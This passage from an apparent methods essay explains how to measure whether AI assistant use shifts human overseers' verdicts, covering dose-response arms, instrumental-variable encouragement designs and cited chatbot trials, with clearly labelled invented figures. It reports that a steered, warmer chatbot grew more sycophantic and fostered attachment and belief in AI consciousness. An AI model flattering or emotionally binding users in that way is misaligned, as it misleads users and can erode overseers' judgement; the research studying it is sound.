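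Leaving out the zero-hour arm would be much worse. With only the arms at 2, 5 and 10 hours, a steady effect would still appear as a slope of 0.6 points per hour, and extending the line back to zero would give the correct background change of 9 points. But if the effect is complete by 2 hours, all three arms would rise by 15 points. The line would be flat, so the whole rise would look like background change, even though AI caused 6 of the 15 points.

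According to the FDA, researchers discover "all too" often at the end of a drug trial that every dose was too high. A placebo group can still show that all the doses worked, but not how small a dose would have been enough. In the invented panel, the arm without AI would reveal the 6-point effect, none of which a 2-hour cap would prevent. The developer would need another arm at, say, half an hour a week to learn where the effect begins.

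If the developer kept everyone in one group and raised their weekly hours of AI use each quarter, from 0 to 2 to 5 to 10, approval could rise because of background change even if AI had no effect. A parallel group without AI would account for the background change, but the developer still couldn't tell the effect of more weekly hours from the effect of having used AI for longer. Giving each overseer several doses in random order would separate dose from time only if overseers returned to their old standards between doses, which they wouldn't do because value drift is lasting by definition.

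Adjusting doses in response to verdicts can also mislead. If a manager cuts AI time for overseers whose verdicts are shifting, the people still using it for 10 hours will be those it hardly affects, and heavy use will look harmless. The FDA describes a similar problem in drug trials where doctors raise the dose only for patients who haven't responded, which makes the drug's effect falsely appear to peak below the highest dose. The developer should fix the doses in advance and compare overseers by the dose they were assigned, since the hours they actually use are partly their own choice.

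### Bradford Hill's gradient

Researchers also use dose patterns to judge causation when they can't assign doses. In *The Environment and Disease*, the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal. One was a "biological gradient", meaning that the outcome changes steadily with the dose. For example, lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 doctors a year among those who didn't smoke, 0.57 among those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 among those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 among those who smoked 25 or more.

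Nobody had assigned those doctors to smoke, so something else about smokers might have caused the cancer. The gradient makes most such explanations less plausible, because the other factor would have to be closely tied to how much the doctors smoked as well as whether they smoked. Hill thought such a factor should be easy to detect.

A gradient doesn't rule out every rival cause, because a rival cause can have a gradient too. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of active tuberculosis, which might become more common as people drink more only because overcrowding also increases with drinking. The same could happen in the invented panel if overseers chose their own hours and those already growing more permissive used AI the most. Approval could then rise by exactly 9, 10.2, 12 and 15 points even if AI had no effect.

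With randomly assigned doses, the developer doesn't need a gradient to rule out this kind of selection. A difference between any two arms that is larger than chance would produce is evidence that the assigned conditions caused it. A gradient can still help show which part of those conditions mattered. Suppose every overseer who gets AI first attends a training session that encourages leniency. The session alone could produce rises of 9, 15, 15 and 15, which would look like an AI effect that is complete by 2 hours. It could not easily produce rises of 9, 10.2, 12 and 15, because everyone with AI attended the same session.

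Some other possible causes also increase with the dose. Overseers who spend ten hours with an assistant may spend ten fewer hours with colleagues, so any effect could come from the lost conversations rather than from what the assistant wrote. Overseers who use AI more may also learn more about how AI systems fail, so the developer would still need anchor cases and factual questions even with a gradient.

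A missing dose-response gradient is weak evidence against causation. The effect may begin only above a threshold, as with allergens, or be complete at the lowest dose tested. It may also run in opposite directions for different people and cancel out in the average. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* cites asthma research in which inhaled corticosteroids presumably improved lung function, but larger doses didn't improve it further. Hill himself wrote that none of his nine considerations "can be required as a sine qua non".

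### Minutes that participants chose

Two month-long trials show why it matters what researchers randomize. The first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. It did not assign the amount of use beyond the five-minute minimum. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28.

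People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and socialized less at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. They also scored higher on emotional dependence on the chatbot. These are correlations rather than evidence of a dose-response effect, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, although other parts of the trial were randomized. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have used it more and also been lonelier at the end of the month. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day can't remove the effect of a later event like this.

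Adjusting for time also weakens some of the comparisons that Fang and colleagues did randomize. Participants with either voice were less lonely than those with text, but only in an analysis that compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. The assigned mode had affected that time. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. At 6 minutes a day, the analysis therefore compares text users who were keener than most with ordinary users of the expressive voice. This can bring back the differences between people that random assignment had removed. Comparing the groups as assigned would avoid the problem.

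Average loneliness and socializing also fell slightly over the month. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because every participant used a chatbot. Randomly assigning 5, 15 or 30 minutes a day would have shown whether longer use makes people lonelier, but separating the chatbot's overall effect from the season's would still have required a group that used no chatbot.

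Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, asked one group to talk to an assigned chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least 10 minutes a day over five weeks. They asked a comparison group, included partly to account for seasonal influences, to use AI as usual. Eighty-nine people in the active group and 60 in the comparison group finished the study. The researchers report that attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the active group.

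That comparison has only two levels of use, and usual use is not zero. Active users also rated the chatbot they had been given, while the others rated AI in general, so some of the difference in attachment may come from what each group was rating. A trial of overseers can avoid this problem by having participants in every arm judge the same anchor cases.

### Five levels of warmth

In the second trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomized the dose itself (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). The dose was how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, through warmth, humour, simulated emotion and claims about its own life. To vary it, they used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal signals while it processes text. They trained the vector so that adding it made the model, Llama-3.1-70B,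 act more like a friend, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal.

A multiplier sets how much of the vector is added, and Kirk and colleagues used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Before the main trial, they asked 297 people to rate conversations at different settings. Perceived warmth rose roughly in a straight line with the multiplier, and the replies stayed about equally coherent. If the steps in dose had been uneven, they alone could have produced a curve in the main results.

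The doses still differed in more than warmth. Tests showed that as the multiplier rose, the model also became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. People's reactions to the warmest setting could therefore be partly due to sycophancy. A developer who varied an assistant's slant towards leniency would have the same problem if the slant also changed how accurate or confident it was.

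The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, with about 400 at each setting. They talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and rated how engaging and likeable it was on scales from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 7.4 points higher for engagement and 5.4 for likeability at the two warm settings than at the two cold ones. But appeal, attachment to the chatbot and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at 0.5 rather than at 1.

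Comparing only the averages for warm and cold settings can miss a curved response. At the end of the month, participants could finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% chose to say goodbye. The warm and cold settings didn't differ significantly on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, but the individual settings differed by more than chance would explain.

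The same doses can also produce a curve for one outcome and a straight line for another. Belief that AI systems are actually conscious rose steadily with warmth, and was 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale at the warm settings than at the cold ones. A dose that seems safe by one measure may therefore be unsafe by another. In a trial of overseers, leniency might level off above 2 hours of AI use a week while the weight overseers give to candour keeps falling.

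### Changes from the first session to the twentieth

The effect of warmth also changed over the month. In the first session, participants rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the warm chatbots and risen for the cold ones. Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased at every warmth setting, and somewhat more at the warmer ones. Most of that increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

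A single-session study would thus have exaggerated the lasting appeal of a warm chatbot and missed much of the attachment that came later. Developers often train chatbots on ratings from short, separate conversations, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run.

To study repeated exposure, the researchers also recruited 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot in one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool of UK adults, and the researchers randomized the chatbot's warmth within each group. But they did not randomize who had one session and who had a month of sessions, so people who agreed to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may have liked chatbots more to begin with.

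People in the month-long group had about twice the odds of saying goodbye. Repeated conversations may have caused that, but so may differences between the people who joined each group, and Kirk and colleagues call the comparison non-causal. If they had recruited everyone for either schedule and then assigned the number of sessions at random, that number would have been a randomized dose too.

The results on AI consciousness are somewhat more informative because they compare warm with cold chatbots within each group. After a month of conversations, warmth raised belief in AI consciousness by 4.9 points. Among people who had only one session, the effect was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. Different starting beliefs in the two groups can't easily explain this difference, since random assignment balanced those beliefs across the settings within each group. But the month-long group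 answered right after their last conversation, while the others had gone about a month without one. A single session might have had a larger effect that had faded by then, so the results don't show that repeated conversations are needed to change these beliefs.

### Doses of slant for overseers

Neither Fang and colleagues nor Kirk and colleagues measured overseers' verdicts. The closest result is from Kirk and colleagues' trial, where participants' ratings of a chatbot changed as they gained experience with it, even though its setting stayed the same. This result is relevant because developers use similar ratings in training. But the participants had a new conversation each day, so they weren't judging anchor cases, and finding a reply less engaging is different from deciding that it is unacceptable.

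Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss moral dilemmas with the chatbot every week, but left those results for a separate paper. Teng and colleagues measured moral ratings, but they told the chatbot in every persuasive conversation to influence the rating subtly, so they couldn't compare weak with strong persuasion.

A developer could adapt the steering method to overseers by making an assistant favour leniency or strictness to different degrees. Suppose approval in the invented panel rises by 12 points with a strict assistant, 15 with an unslanted one and 18 with a lenient one. Each step towards leniency adds 3 points. The developer doesn't need an AI-free group to learn this, because background change affects all three arms. But the 15 points in the middle arm combine 9 points of background change with 6 from using an assistant at all, and the developer can separate them only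 by adding an arm without AI. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people assigned a multiplier of zero likewise used the ordinary chatbot, so their results couldn't show how people would have changed without one.

Researchers can control an assistant's slant more easily than how many hours an overseer spends with a chatbot, since overseers can use another one at home. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner, the steered model's warmth score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models given only written instructions moved by about 4 points.

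## How does random encouragement identify an effect of AI use?

A developer can't fully enforce a ban on AI, and some overseers would refuse to join a trial that required one, as some of METR's software developers did. Others might object to compulsory use. Randomized encouragement requires neither a ban nor compulsory use, because the researchers randomize only the encouragement.

Suppose the developer of the invented panel enlarges it to 2,200 overseers and encourages a random 1,100 of them to use AI, with a free subscription and reminders. After a year, 70% of the encouraged overseers use AI regularly, compared with 40% of the others. The encouraged group approves 52.8% of the anchor cases, compared with 51.0% for the other group. These figures are invented.

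The difference of 1.8 percentage points is the intention-to-treat effect. It is the effect of the encouragement averaged over all the invented overseers, most of whom would have made the same choice about AI without it. If the encouragement affected verdicts only by changing who used AI, the whole difference must come from the 30% whose use changed. Dividing 1.8 by 0.30 gives an average effect of 6 percentage points for those people.

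Statisticians call the encouragement an instrument, meaning something that changes whether people use AI but is otherwise unrelated to their verdicts. The division is valid only under certain assumptions about how people respond to the encouragement.

### Four kinds of overseer

Let Z be 1 for an encouraged overseer and 0 for anyone else. Each overseer has two possible choices about AI, D(1) if encouraged and D(0) if not, where 1 means regular use and 0 means no regular use. That allows four types of people:

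| Type | Without encouragement, D(0) | With encouragement, D(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | uses AI | uses AI |
| Never-taker | doesn't | doesn't |
| Complier | doesn't | uses AI |
| Defier | uses AI | doesn't |

A defier might be someone who liked the chatbot until management began to promote it.

The developer sees only one of each person's two choices, so it can't tell whether an encouraged overseer who uses AI is an always-taker or a complier. A person's type also depends on the encouragement. Someone might ignore a weekly reminder but respond to $15 an hour, which would make them a never-taker in a trial that used the reminder and a complier in one that used the payment.

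### What the developer has to assume

Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993) set out the assumptions that connect the ratio to compliers in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*. In the final version (1996), they applied these assumptions to the Vietnam draft. A lottery number determined each man's draft priority, so they used it as an instrument to estimate how military service affected mortality.

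Let Y(d, z) be an overseer's approval rate at the end of the year with AI use d and encouragement z.

| Assumption | In symbols | In the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | each person's D and Y depend only on his or her own Z and D | one overseer's subscription doesn't affect a colleague's AI use or verdicts |
| Random assignment | Z is independent of D(0), D(1) and every Y(d, z) | software chooses whom to encourage |
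| Exclusion | Y(d, 1) = Y(d, 0) for d = 0 and d = 1 | encouragement affects verdicts only through AI use |
| Relevance | the average of D(1) − D(0) is not zero | encouragement changes how many people use AI |
| Monotonicity | D(1) ≥ D(0) for everyone | there are no defiers |

The developer can guarantee random assignment by carrying it out properly, and can check relevance by comparing 70% with 40%. The other three assumptions are harder to check. *Empirical Strategies in Economics*, Angrist's (2022) Nobel lecture, likewise separates the independence that random assignment provides from exclusion, which is more controversial. Exclusion would fail, for example, if the reminders themselves put overseers in a more lenient mood.

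The working paper *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* showed that a valid instrument isn't enough by itself to identify a meaningful average effect. Researchers also need a condition on how the instrument changes participation, such as monotonicity. Without monotonicity, the ratio subtracts the effect on defiers from the effect on compliers, and de Chaisemartin (2017) warns that the result could be very misleading.

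### From 1.8 points to 6

Exclusion means that approval depends on AI use and not separately on encouragement, so Y(d, z) can be shortened to Y(d). Encouraging an overseer then changes his or her approval rate by

[D(1) − D(0)] × [Y(1) − Y(0)]

The first bracket is 0 for always-takers and never-takers, because encouragement doesn't change what they do. It is 1 for compliers and would be −1 for defiers, but monotonicity rules them out. Only compliers contribute to the average over the panel:

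effect of encouragement on approval = share of compliers × average of Y(1) − Y(0) among compliers

With random assignment and no interference, the difference in approval between the two groups estimates the left side. In the invented trial it is 1.8 points. The average of D(1) − D(0) is simply the share of compliers, so the difference in use between the groups estimates that share, 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Dividing one by the other gives the complier effect:

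(52.8 − 51.0) ÷ (0.70 − 0.40) = 6 points

Relevance means that encouragement changes some people's use. Without it, we would be dividing by zero. Imbens and Angrist (1994) named the result of the division the local average treatment effect, "local" because it applies only to people whose use the encouragement changes.

The next table gives one set of invented approval rates that would produce these results:

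| Type (all figures invented) | Share of panel | Approval if not encouraged | Approval if encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 40% | 57% | 57% |
| Never-takers | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| Compliers | 30% | 49% | 55% |
| Everyone | 100% | 51.0% | 52.8% |

The developer can't sort individual overseers into these rows but can work out the approval rates. Without defiers, every AI user in the unencouraged group is an always-taker, so always-takers approve 57%. Every non-user in the encouraged group is a never-taker, so never-takers approve 45%. Non-users in the unencouraged group approve 47%, and half of them are never-takers, so the other half, the compliers, must approve 49%. The same reasoning applied to encouraged users shows that compliers approve 55% when they use AI.

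The invented panel approved 40% of cases in January. If the compliers also approved 40%, their approval would have risen by 9 points without AI and by 15 with it, so 9 points would be background change and 6 would be the effect of AI. The developer could check the compliers' January rate by applying the same method to the January verdicts. The developer can't split the always-takers' invented 17-point rise this way, because they use AI in both groups and nobody sees what they would have done without it. Their rise could be all background change or partly an effect of AI.

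### Why not compare users with non-users?

The same invented trial has 1,210 AI users and 990 non-users. Users approve 56.5% of cases and non-users 46.3%, a gap of about 10 points instead of 6. Most users are always-takers and two-thirds of non-users are never-takers, so part of the 10 points may be a selection gap rather than an effect of AI.

The ratio keeps all 1,100 people in each group, whether or not they used AI. Dropping everyone who ignored the encouragement and everyone who used AI without it would undo the random assignment, because it removes never-takers from the encouraged group and always-takers from the unencouraged group. Encouraged users approve 56.1% and unencouraged non-users 47%, so comparing only these people still leaves a false gap of 9 points.

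Researchers usually calculate the ratio with two-stage least squares, which uses two regressions. The first predicts each overseer's AI use from encouragement alone. In the invented trial, it predicts 0.70 for everyone in the encouraged group and 0.40 for everyone else. The second relates approval to predicted use instead of actual use. Predicted use differs by 0.30 between the groups and approval differs by 1.8 points, so the slope is 1.8/0.30, or 6. An overseer's taste for AI can't bias the slope, because predicted use depends only on random assignment.

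With a single encouragement and no other information, the regressions give the same estimate as dividing 1.8 by 0.30. They can also include each overseer's age, job and January verdicts, which usually makes the estimate more precise, and they can combine several encouragements, such as reminders for some overseers and payments for others. Exposure can also be treated as an amount. If the invented encouragement had raised average use by 2 hours a week, the estimate would be 0.9 points per weekly hour of use.

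In these broader cases, the estimate is a weighted average of different effects. When use is measured in hours, the most weight goes to the people whose use the encouragement changed most and to the range of hours where it changed use most. If the encouragement mainly led non-users to try an hour a week, the estimate would be little evidence about the effect of going from five hours to ten, and it could differ from the slope in a trial that assigned hours directly.

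### Access to uncensored news in Beijing

Encouragement has to change people's behaviour, and an experiment in China shows that free access may not be enough. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, surveyed 1,807 students at two Beijing universities and set aside 331 who already used tools to bypass internet censorship. They offered a random two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to such a tool. They also randomly chose two-thirds to encourage to read foreign news, which created four groups:

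| | Not encouraged | Encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| No free access | 185 | 328 |
| Free access | 313 | 650 |

Only 53% of the students who received access without encouragement activated the subscription, despite six reminders. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free account on a video-streaming service activated it within a week. Fewer than 5% of the active users without encouragement regularly visited foreign news sites.

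The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, Chen and Yang sent newsletters about blocked websites, and students' reading hardly changed. They then ran four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition, and paid $2.50 for a correct answer in each round. Encouraged students with access now spent 5.6 minutes a week on the site. Over the 14 months after the encouragement ended, encouraged students who had activated the tool still spent 4.4 more minutes a week there than students who had activated it without encouragement. The encouragement also raised the activation rate by 15 percentage points.

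Students with both access and encouragement also became more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan to leave China for graduate school. When Chen and Yang ranked students on all their measures of knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and behaviour, the median student in this group rose from the 47th percentile to the 55th over the experiment. Some of this could reflect learning rather than changed values, because the students also found out about events that Chinese media had censored.

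That 8-percentile move is the combined effect of access and encouragement, not a complier effect. Dividing the encouragement's effect on attitudes by the 15-point rise in activation would be wrong, because students who would have activated the tool anyway also began to read foreign news. The developer of the invented panel could make the same mistake if a free subscription turned light users into heavy ones. Hours of use would be a better measure than the share of regular users, which would not reflect this change.

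The 328 students who got encouragement without access helped test the exclusion assumption. Chen and Yang worried that the newsletters might affect students' answers by endorsing particular websites or changing how they saw the government. These students read the same material but couldn't open the blocked sites without their own tool. They differed little from the 185 who got neither encouragement nor access, which suggests the newsletters had little effect by themselves. A developer would struggle to copy this test because overseers encouraged to use AI can easily find a chatbot.

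### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

A larger payment can change behaviour quickly. In 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers and offered 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. The paid viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week in September. Picot writes in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that Chen and Yang's work inspired the study's design.

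Broockman and Kalla regularly quizzed these viewers on CNN's coverage to check that they had watched. But they didn't tell the paid viewers to stop watching Fox, according to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction. The payment could therefore affect opinions both by adding hours of CNN and by replacing some hours of Fox, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The *Columbia Journalism Review* (2022) reported that a month of different news changed some of the paid viewers' factual beliefs, as well as their views on voting by mail and on Donald Trump. It didn't change which party they identified with, which is a more basic political attachment than those specific opinions.

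Broockman told The College Fix, a news site about universities, that participants returned to their old viewing habits and beliefs once the payments stopped. If so, researchers who test overseers only while paying them could mistake a temporary shift for value drift. In the Beijing experiment, by contrast, students' reading and attitudes were still different more than a year after the encouragement ended.

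Both experiments also left out most people who would have been always-takers. Chen and Yang excluded students who already had a way around censorship, and Broockman and Kalla chose Fox viewers who watched less than 30 minutes of CNN a month. Encouragement could therefore change the behavior of a larger share of participants. A developer would have trouble finding overseers who don't already use AI.

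### Three emails before an exam

*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports an experiment with an AI assistant that many people already used. Gallegos built a version of ChatGPT for an econometrics course at a Chilean university. University rules didn't allow him to keep students from using it, so everyone could find it on the course platform. In the days before the midterm, he sent three emails promoting it to a random third of the class. The analysis covered 303 students, 101 of whom he had encouraged.

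In the control group, 66% of students knew about the assistant and 51% used it. Encouragement raised awareness by 21 percentage points but use by only 11, and the increase in use was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. Midterm grades were 0.05 standard deviations higher in the encouraged group, a difference that was far from statistically significant.

Dividing the 0.05 by the 11-point increase in use gives an effect of about half a standard deviation per additional user. Gallegos estimated it as 0.48, with a standard error of 1.04. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 1.6 standard deviations to a gain of 2.5. Even that range may be too narrow, because the emails changed use so little. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether using the assistant helped, did nothing or did harm.

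Gallegos's main analysis instead divides by the increase in awareness, which gives 0.25 standard deviations. This estimates how learning that the assistant exists affected the students who learned of it from the emails, many of whom never used it. A developer who wants to know how AI use affects verdicts should divide by the change in use.

Before the final exam, Gallegos randomly assigned the students again and emailed about half of them advice on using the assistant as a tutor, such as asking it for practice questions instead of answers. Use again rose by 11 points, but this time grades also rose, by a statistically significant 0.22 standard deviations. Gallegos concludes that guidance on how to use AI matters more than getting students to adopt it.

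That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. The first trial's estimate is so imprecise that it is also compatible with a gain of 0.22, and the difference between the two estimates is only about as large as its standard error. The exams also differed, and the final had higher stakes.

The second trial shows why researchers need to choose the exposure carefully. Dividing 0.22 by the 11-point rise in use would imply that each new user gained 2 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. The emails also advised existing users on how to study, so exclusion would fail if the exposure were use of the assistant. Gallegos avoided this problem by treating the guidance as the exposure. The emails raised the share of students who had received it by 58 points, which implies a gain of 0.39 standard deviations from guidance.

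Gallegos measured grades, not values or verdicts, but such a small rise in use would also be a problem in a study of overseers. If encouragement raised AI use by only 11 points in the invented panel, a complier effect of 6 points would produce a difference of 0.7 points between the groups. By the final exam, 95% of Gallegos's control group used some AI tool for studying, so encouraging AI use in general could have changed the behaviour of at most one student in twenty.

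Where nearly everyone already uses AI, a developer could pay a random half of the overseers to avoid it. Suppose, with invented figures, that this bonus cut regular use from 95% to 65% and lowered approval by 1.8 points. Dividing −1.8 by −0.30 again gives 6 points, but the compliers are now people who would use AI without the bonus and give it up to earn the money. They may have used AI for years before the trial. Since value drift is lasting, a year without AI might not undo earlier changes. The 6 points would then measure only what another year of use added.

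## When would an encouragement estimate mislead?

The 6-point estimate for the invented panel depends on exclusion, relevance and monotonicity, and working overseers could easily violate all three.

### Reminders that change verdicts directly

Exclusion fails if the encouragement affects verdicts other than through AI use. An overseer whose employer keeps sending reminders about a chatbot may conclude that the employer wants AI to succeed, and approve more answers without ever opening the chatbot. Suppose this signal raises approval by 0.5 percentage points throughout the encouraged group, again an invented figure. The difference between the groups is then 2.3 points instead of 1.8, and dividing by the 30-point rise in use gives 7.7 points instead of 6. In general:

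error in the complier effect = direct effect of the encouragement ÷ rise in use

If the encouragement raised use by only 5 points, the same direct effect would add 10 points to the estimate, making it 16. Recruiting more overseers wouldn't reduce this error, because it isn't due to chance.

Expectations can cause the same problem. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of how AI affects people's performance. The experts noted that researchers often can't keep participants from knowing that they're using AI, so the results may partly reflect what participants expect AI to do. In an encouragement trial, expectations that participants form by using the chatbot are part of its effect, but any that the reminders create violate exclusion.

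A placebo encouragement could help the developer measure the direct effect, but it has to send overseers the same signal as the real one without changing their AI use. A free music subscription would show whether overseers become lenient after a gift, but not whether they respond to their employer's enthusiasm for AI. A message praising the company's AI plans, with no offer or reminder, would be a closer match, provided it didn't lead people to use more AI.

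The developer could also look at overseers whose AI use the encouragement can't change, such as a team whose client forbids AI. If the encouraged members of that team approved 0.5 points more than the others, the developer could subtract 0.5 from the panel's 2.3 and recover the correct figure of 1.8. This correction assumes that the signal affects everyone equally, but people who can't use AI may not care much what their employer thinks of it.

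As another precaution, researchers can use several very different encouragements, such as a free subscription for some overseers and a colleague's demonstration for others. Suppose each has a direct effect of 0.5 points, but the subscription raises use by 30 points and the demonstration by 10. The estimates would be 7.7 and 11, and the disagreement would be a warning. But if the demonstration's direct effect were only a third as large, both estimates would be 7.7 and both would be wrong. Deaton (2010) notes in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development* that instruments can pass formal tests of whether they agree even if every one of them is invalid.

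Disagreement between two estimates isn't proof of a violation either. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on how having children affects parents' work include a section called "Two good instruments, two good answers". A free subscription may mainly attract people who found the chatbot too expensive, while a demonstration may mainly attract people who didn't know what to do with it. If AI affects the two groups differently, the estimates could differ and both be right.

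If the developer can't rule out a direct effect, it can still calculate how much one would change the estimate. *Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) offers methods for instruments that may satisfy exclusion only approximately. In the simplest, the developer chooses a plausible range for the direct effect and recalculates the estimate across it. If up to 0.5 of the invented 1.8-point rise in approval could be a direct effect, the complier effect is between 4.3 and 6 points, before allowing for sampling error. If the encouragement had raised use by only 5 points and approval by 0.3, the same range of direct effects would give estimates from −4 to 6 points.

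The conclusion is only as reliable as the range, which has to come from outside the main comparison, for example from the placebo message or the team that can't use AI. But the developer can always calculate how large a direct effect would explain the whole result. In the original invented trial, that is 1.8 points.

### Little room to encourage more use

Relevance nearly fails if almost everyone already uses AI, as in Gallegos's course by the final exam. AI use could be just as common among overseers, because they work with AI systems for a living.

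A weak instrument, one that hardly changes AI use, makes the estimate both imprecise and biased. If the encouragement did nothing, the two groups would still differ slightly in AI use, because chance would put a few more enthusiasts in one of them. Enthusiasts in the invented panel also approve more cases, so the ratio would tend towards 10 points, the original gap between people who chose AI and people who didn't.

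The usual confidence interval can also be too narrow when the instrument is weak. An Anderson–Rubin interval avoids this by testing possible effects one at a time. For each possible effect, the developer subtracts that many points from every AI user's approval rate. If that effect is the true one and the assumptions hold, the encouraged and unencouraged groups should then have the same average, apart from chance.

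For a guess of 6 points, the encouraged group's average falls by 70% of 6, from 52.8% to 48.6%. The other group's falls by 40% of 6, from 51.0% to 48.6%. The adjusted averages are equal, so the guess fits perfectly. For a guess of 12, they are 44.4% and 46.2%, a gap of 1.8 points. The interval contains every guess that leaves a gap small enough to be due to chance.

Every row of the next table assumes a panel of 2,200, a standard error of 0.6 points for the difference in approval, and a true complier effect of 6 points.

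| Rise in AI use (all figures invented) | Difference in approval | 95% Anderson–Rubin interval for the complier effect |
|---|---|---|
| From 40% to 70% | 1.8 points | about 2 to 10 points |
| From 90% to 95% | 0.3 points | about −20 to 30 points |
| From 94% to 95% | 0.06 points | no effect ruled out |

The last row is the right answer, even though it may look like a failure of the method. If the rise in use might be zero, dividing by it could give any number. But the interval doesn't account for a direct effect of the encouragement, so the developer still has to justify the exclusion assumption separately.

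### Paying overseers to stop

When almost everyone uses AI, there is much more room to reduce use than to increase it. Allcott and colleagues (2020) reduced Facebook use by paying a random group of users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, after excluding people who wanted more than $102 to do it.

Abstaining from AI is harder to verify than deactivating one account, because an overseer can open another chatbot on a phone. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that cheating should be a bigger problem in AI trials than in drug trials, where patients who aren't given the drug probably can't get it. Suppose the bonus cuts use by 20 points in the invented panel, but overseers report a 30-point cut to get the money. Approval would fall by 1.2 points, and dividing that by 0.30 instead of 0.20 would give an effect of 4 points instead of 6.

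The experts suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, incentives for following the rules, and a post-study amnesty for people who admitted breaking them. Some also suggested removing rule-breakers from the data, but in an encouragement trial that would undo the random assignment. The developer should instead keep everyone in their assigned group and use the confessions to correct its figure for AI use.

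A bonus for abstaining can violate exclusion too. Overseers might infer that the employer distrusts AI and judge the chatbot's answers more strictly. If this lowered approval by 0.5 points, the estimate would be −2.3 divided by −0.30, or 7.7 points, the same error as with the reminders. Paying the other group an equal bonus for giving up something unrelated would control for the effect of the money, but not for the message about AI.

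### Overseers who resent the push

Monotonicity fails if the encouragement creates defiers. Reminders could put some people off AI, and an overseer who had been losing interest in the chatbot might return to it after learning that the company would pay her to stop.

Suppose the reminders lead 36% of the invented panel to start using AI and 6% to stop. Use still rises by 30 points, so the developer sees nothing unusual. If AI raises approval by 6 points among the compliers and 12 among the defiers, the estimate is

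(0.36 × 6 − 0.06 × 12) ÷ 0.30 = 4.8 points

That is less than the effect on either group. If the effect on defiers were 2 points, the estimate would be 6.8, which is more than the effect on either group. *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* (Angrist and Imbens, 1995) gives an example in which the treatment helps everyone but the estimate is zero, because there are half as many defiers as compliers and the effect on them is twice as large. Defiers don't bias the estimate if the effect on them is the same as on compliers, but the developer can't check that.

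The best fix is probably to choose an encouragement that nobody would resent. A manager's lecture might lead some people to stop using AI, but a free subscription gives them little reason to. The developer can also check whether use rose in every subgroup it can identify, such as overseers grouped by experience or by trust in management. A fall in any subgroup that is too large to be chance shows that there are defiers, though there may still be some even if use rose in every subgroup.

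### Extra hours that a yes or no leaves out

Encouragement can also lead people who already use AI to use it more, as Chen and Yang's quizzes did with foreign news. Suppose each weekly hour of AI adds 0.6 points to approval in the invented panel. The encouragement leads 30% of overseers to go from no AI to 10 hours a week, which raises their approval by 6 points. It also leads the 40% who would have used AI anyway to go from 5 hours to 10, which raises theirs by 3. Average approval across the panel therefore rises by 0.30 × 6 + 0.40 × 3 = 3 points.

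If the developer records only whether people use AI, it will divide 3 by the 30-point rise in use and get 10 points. That is 4 points too high, because existing users' extra hours raised approval but not the recorded rate of use. Counting only people with at least 8 hours as users wouldn't solve the problem, because use would then rise by 70 points and the estimate would fall to 4.3 points, which is too low.

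*Coarsening Bias* (Marshall 2016) shows that this violates exclusion, because the encouragement affects the outcome through changes in use that the yes-or-no measure misses. If every additional hour changes verdicts in the same direction, the estimate always exaggerates the effect of crossing the line between "no" and "yes". It is accurate only in special cases, such as when the encouragement moves people across that line and past no other level of use.

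Marshall uses data on late high-school education and voting in Britain to show how large the error can be. A higher school-leaving age kept some students in high school for another year but did not lead them to complete it. Recording only whether people had completed high school would have tripled the estimated effect on voting Conservative.

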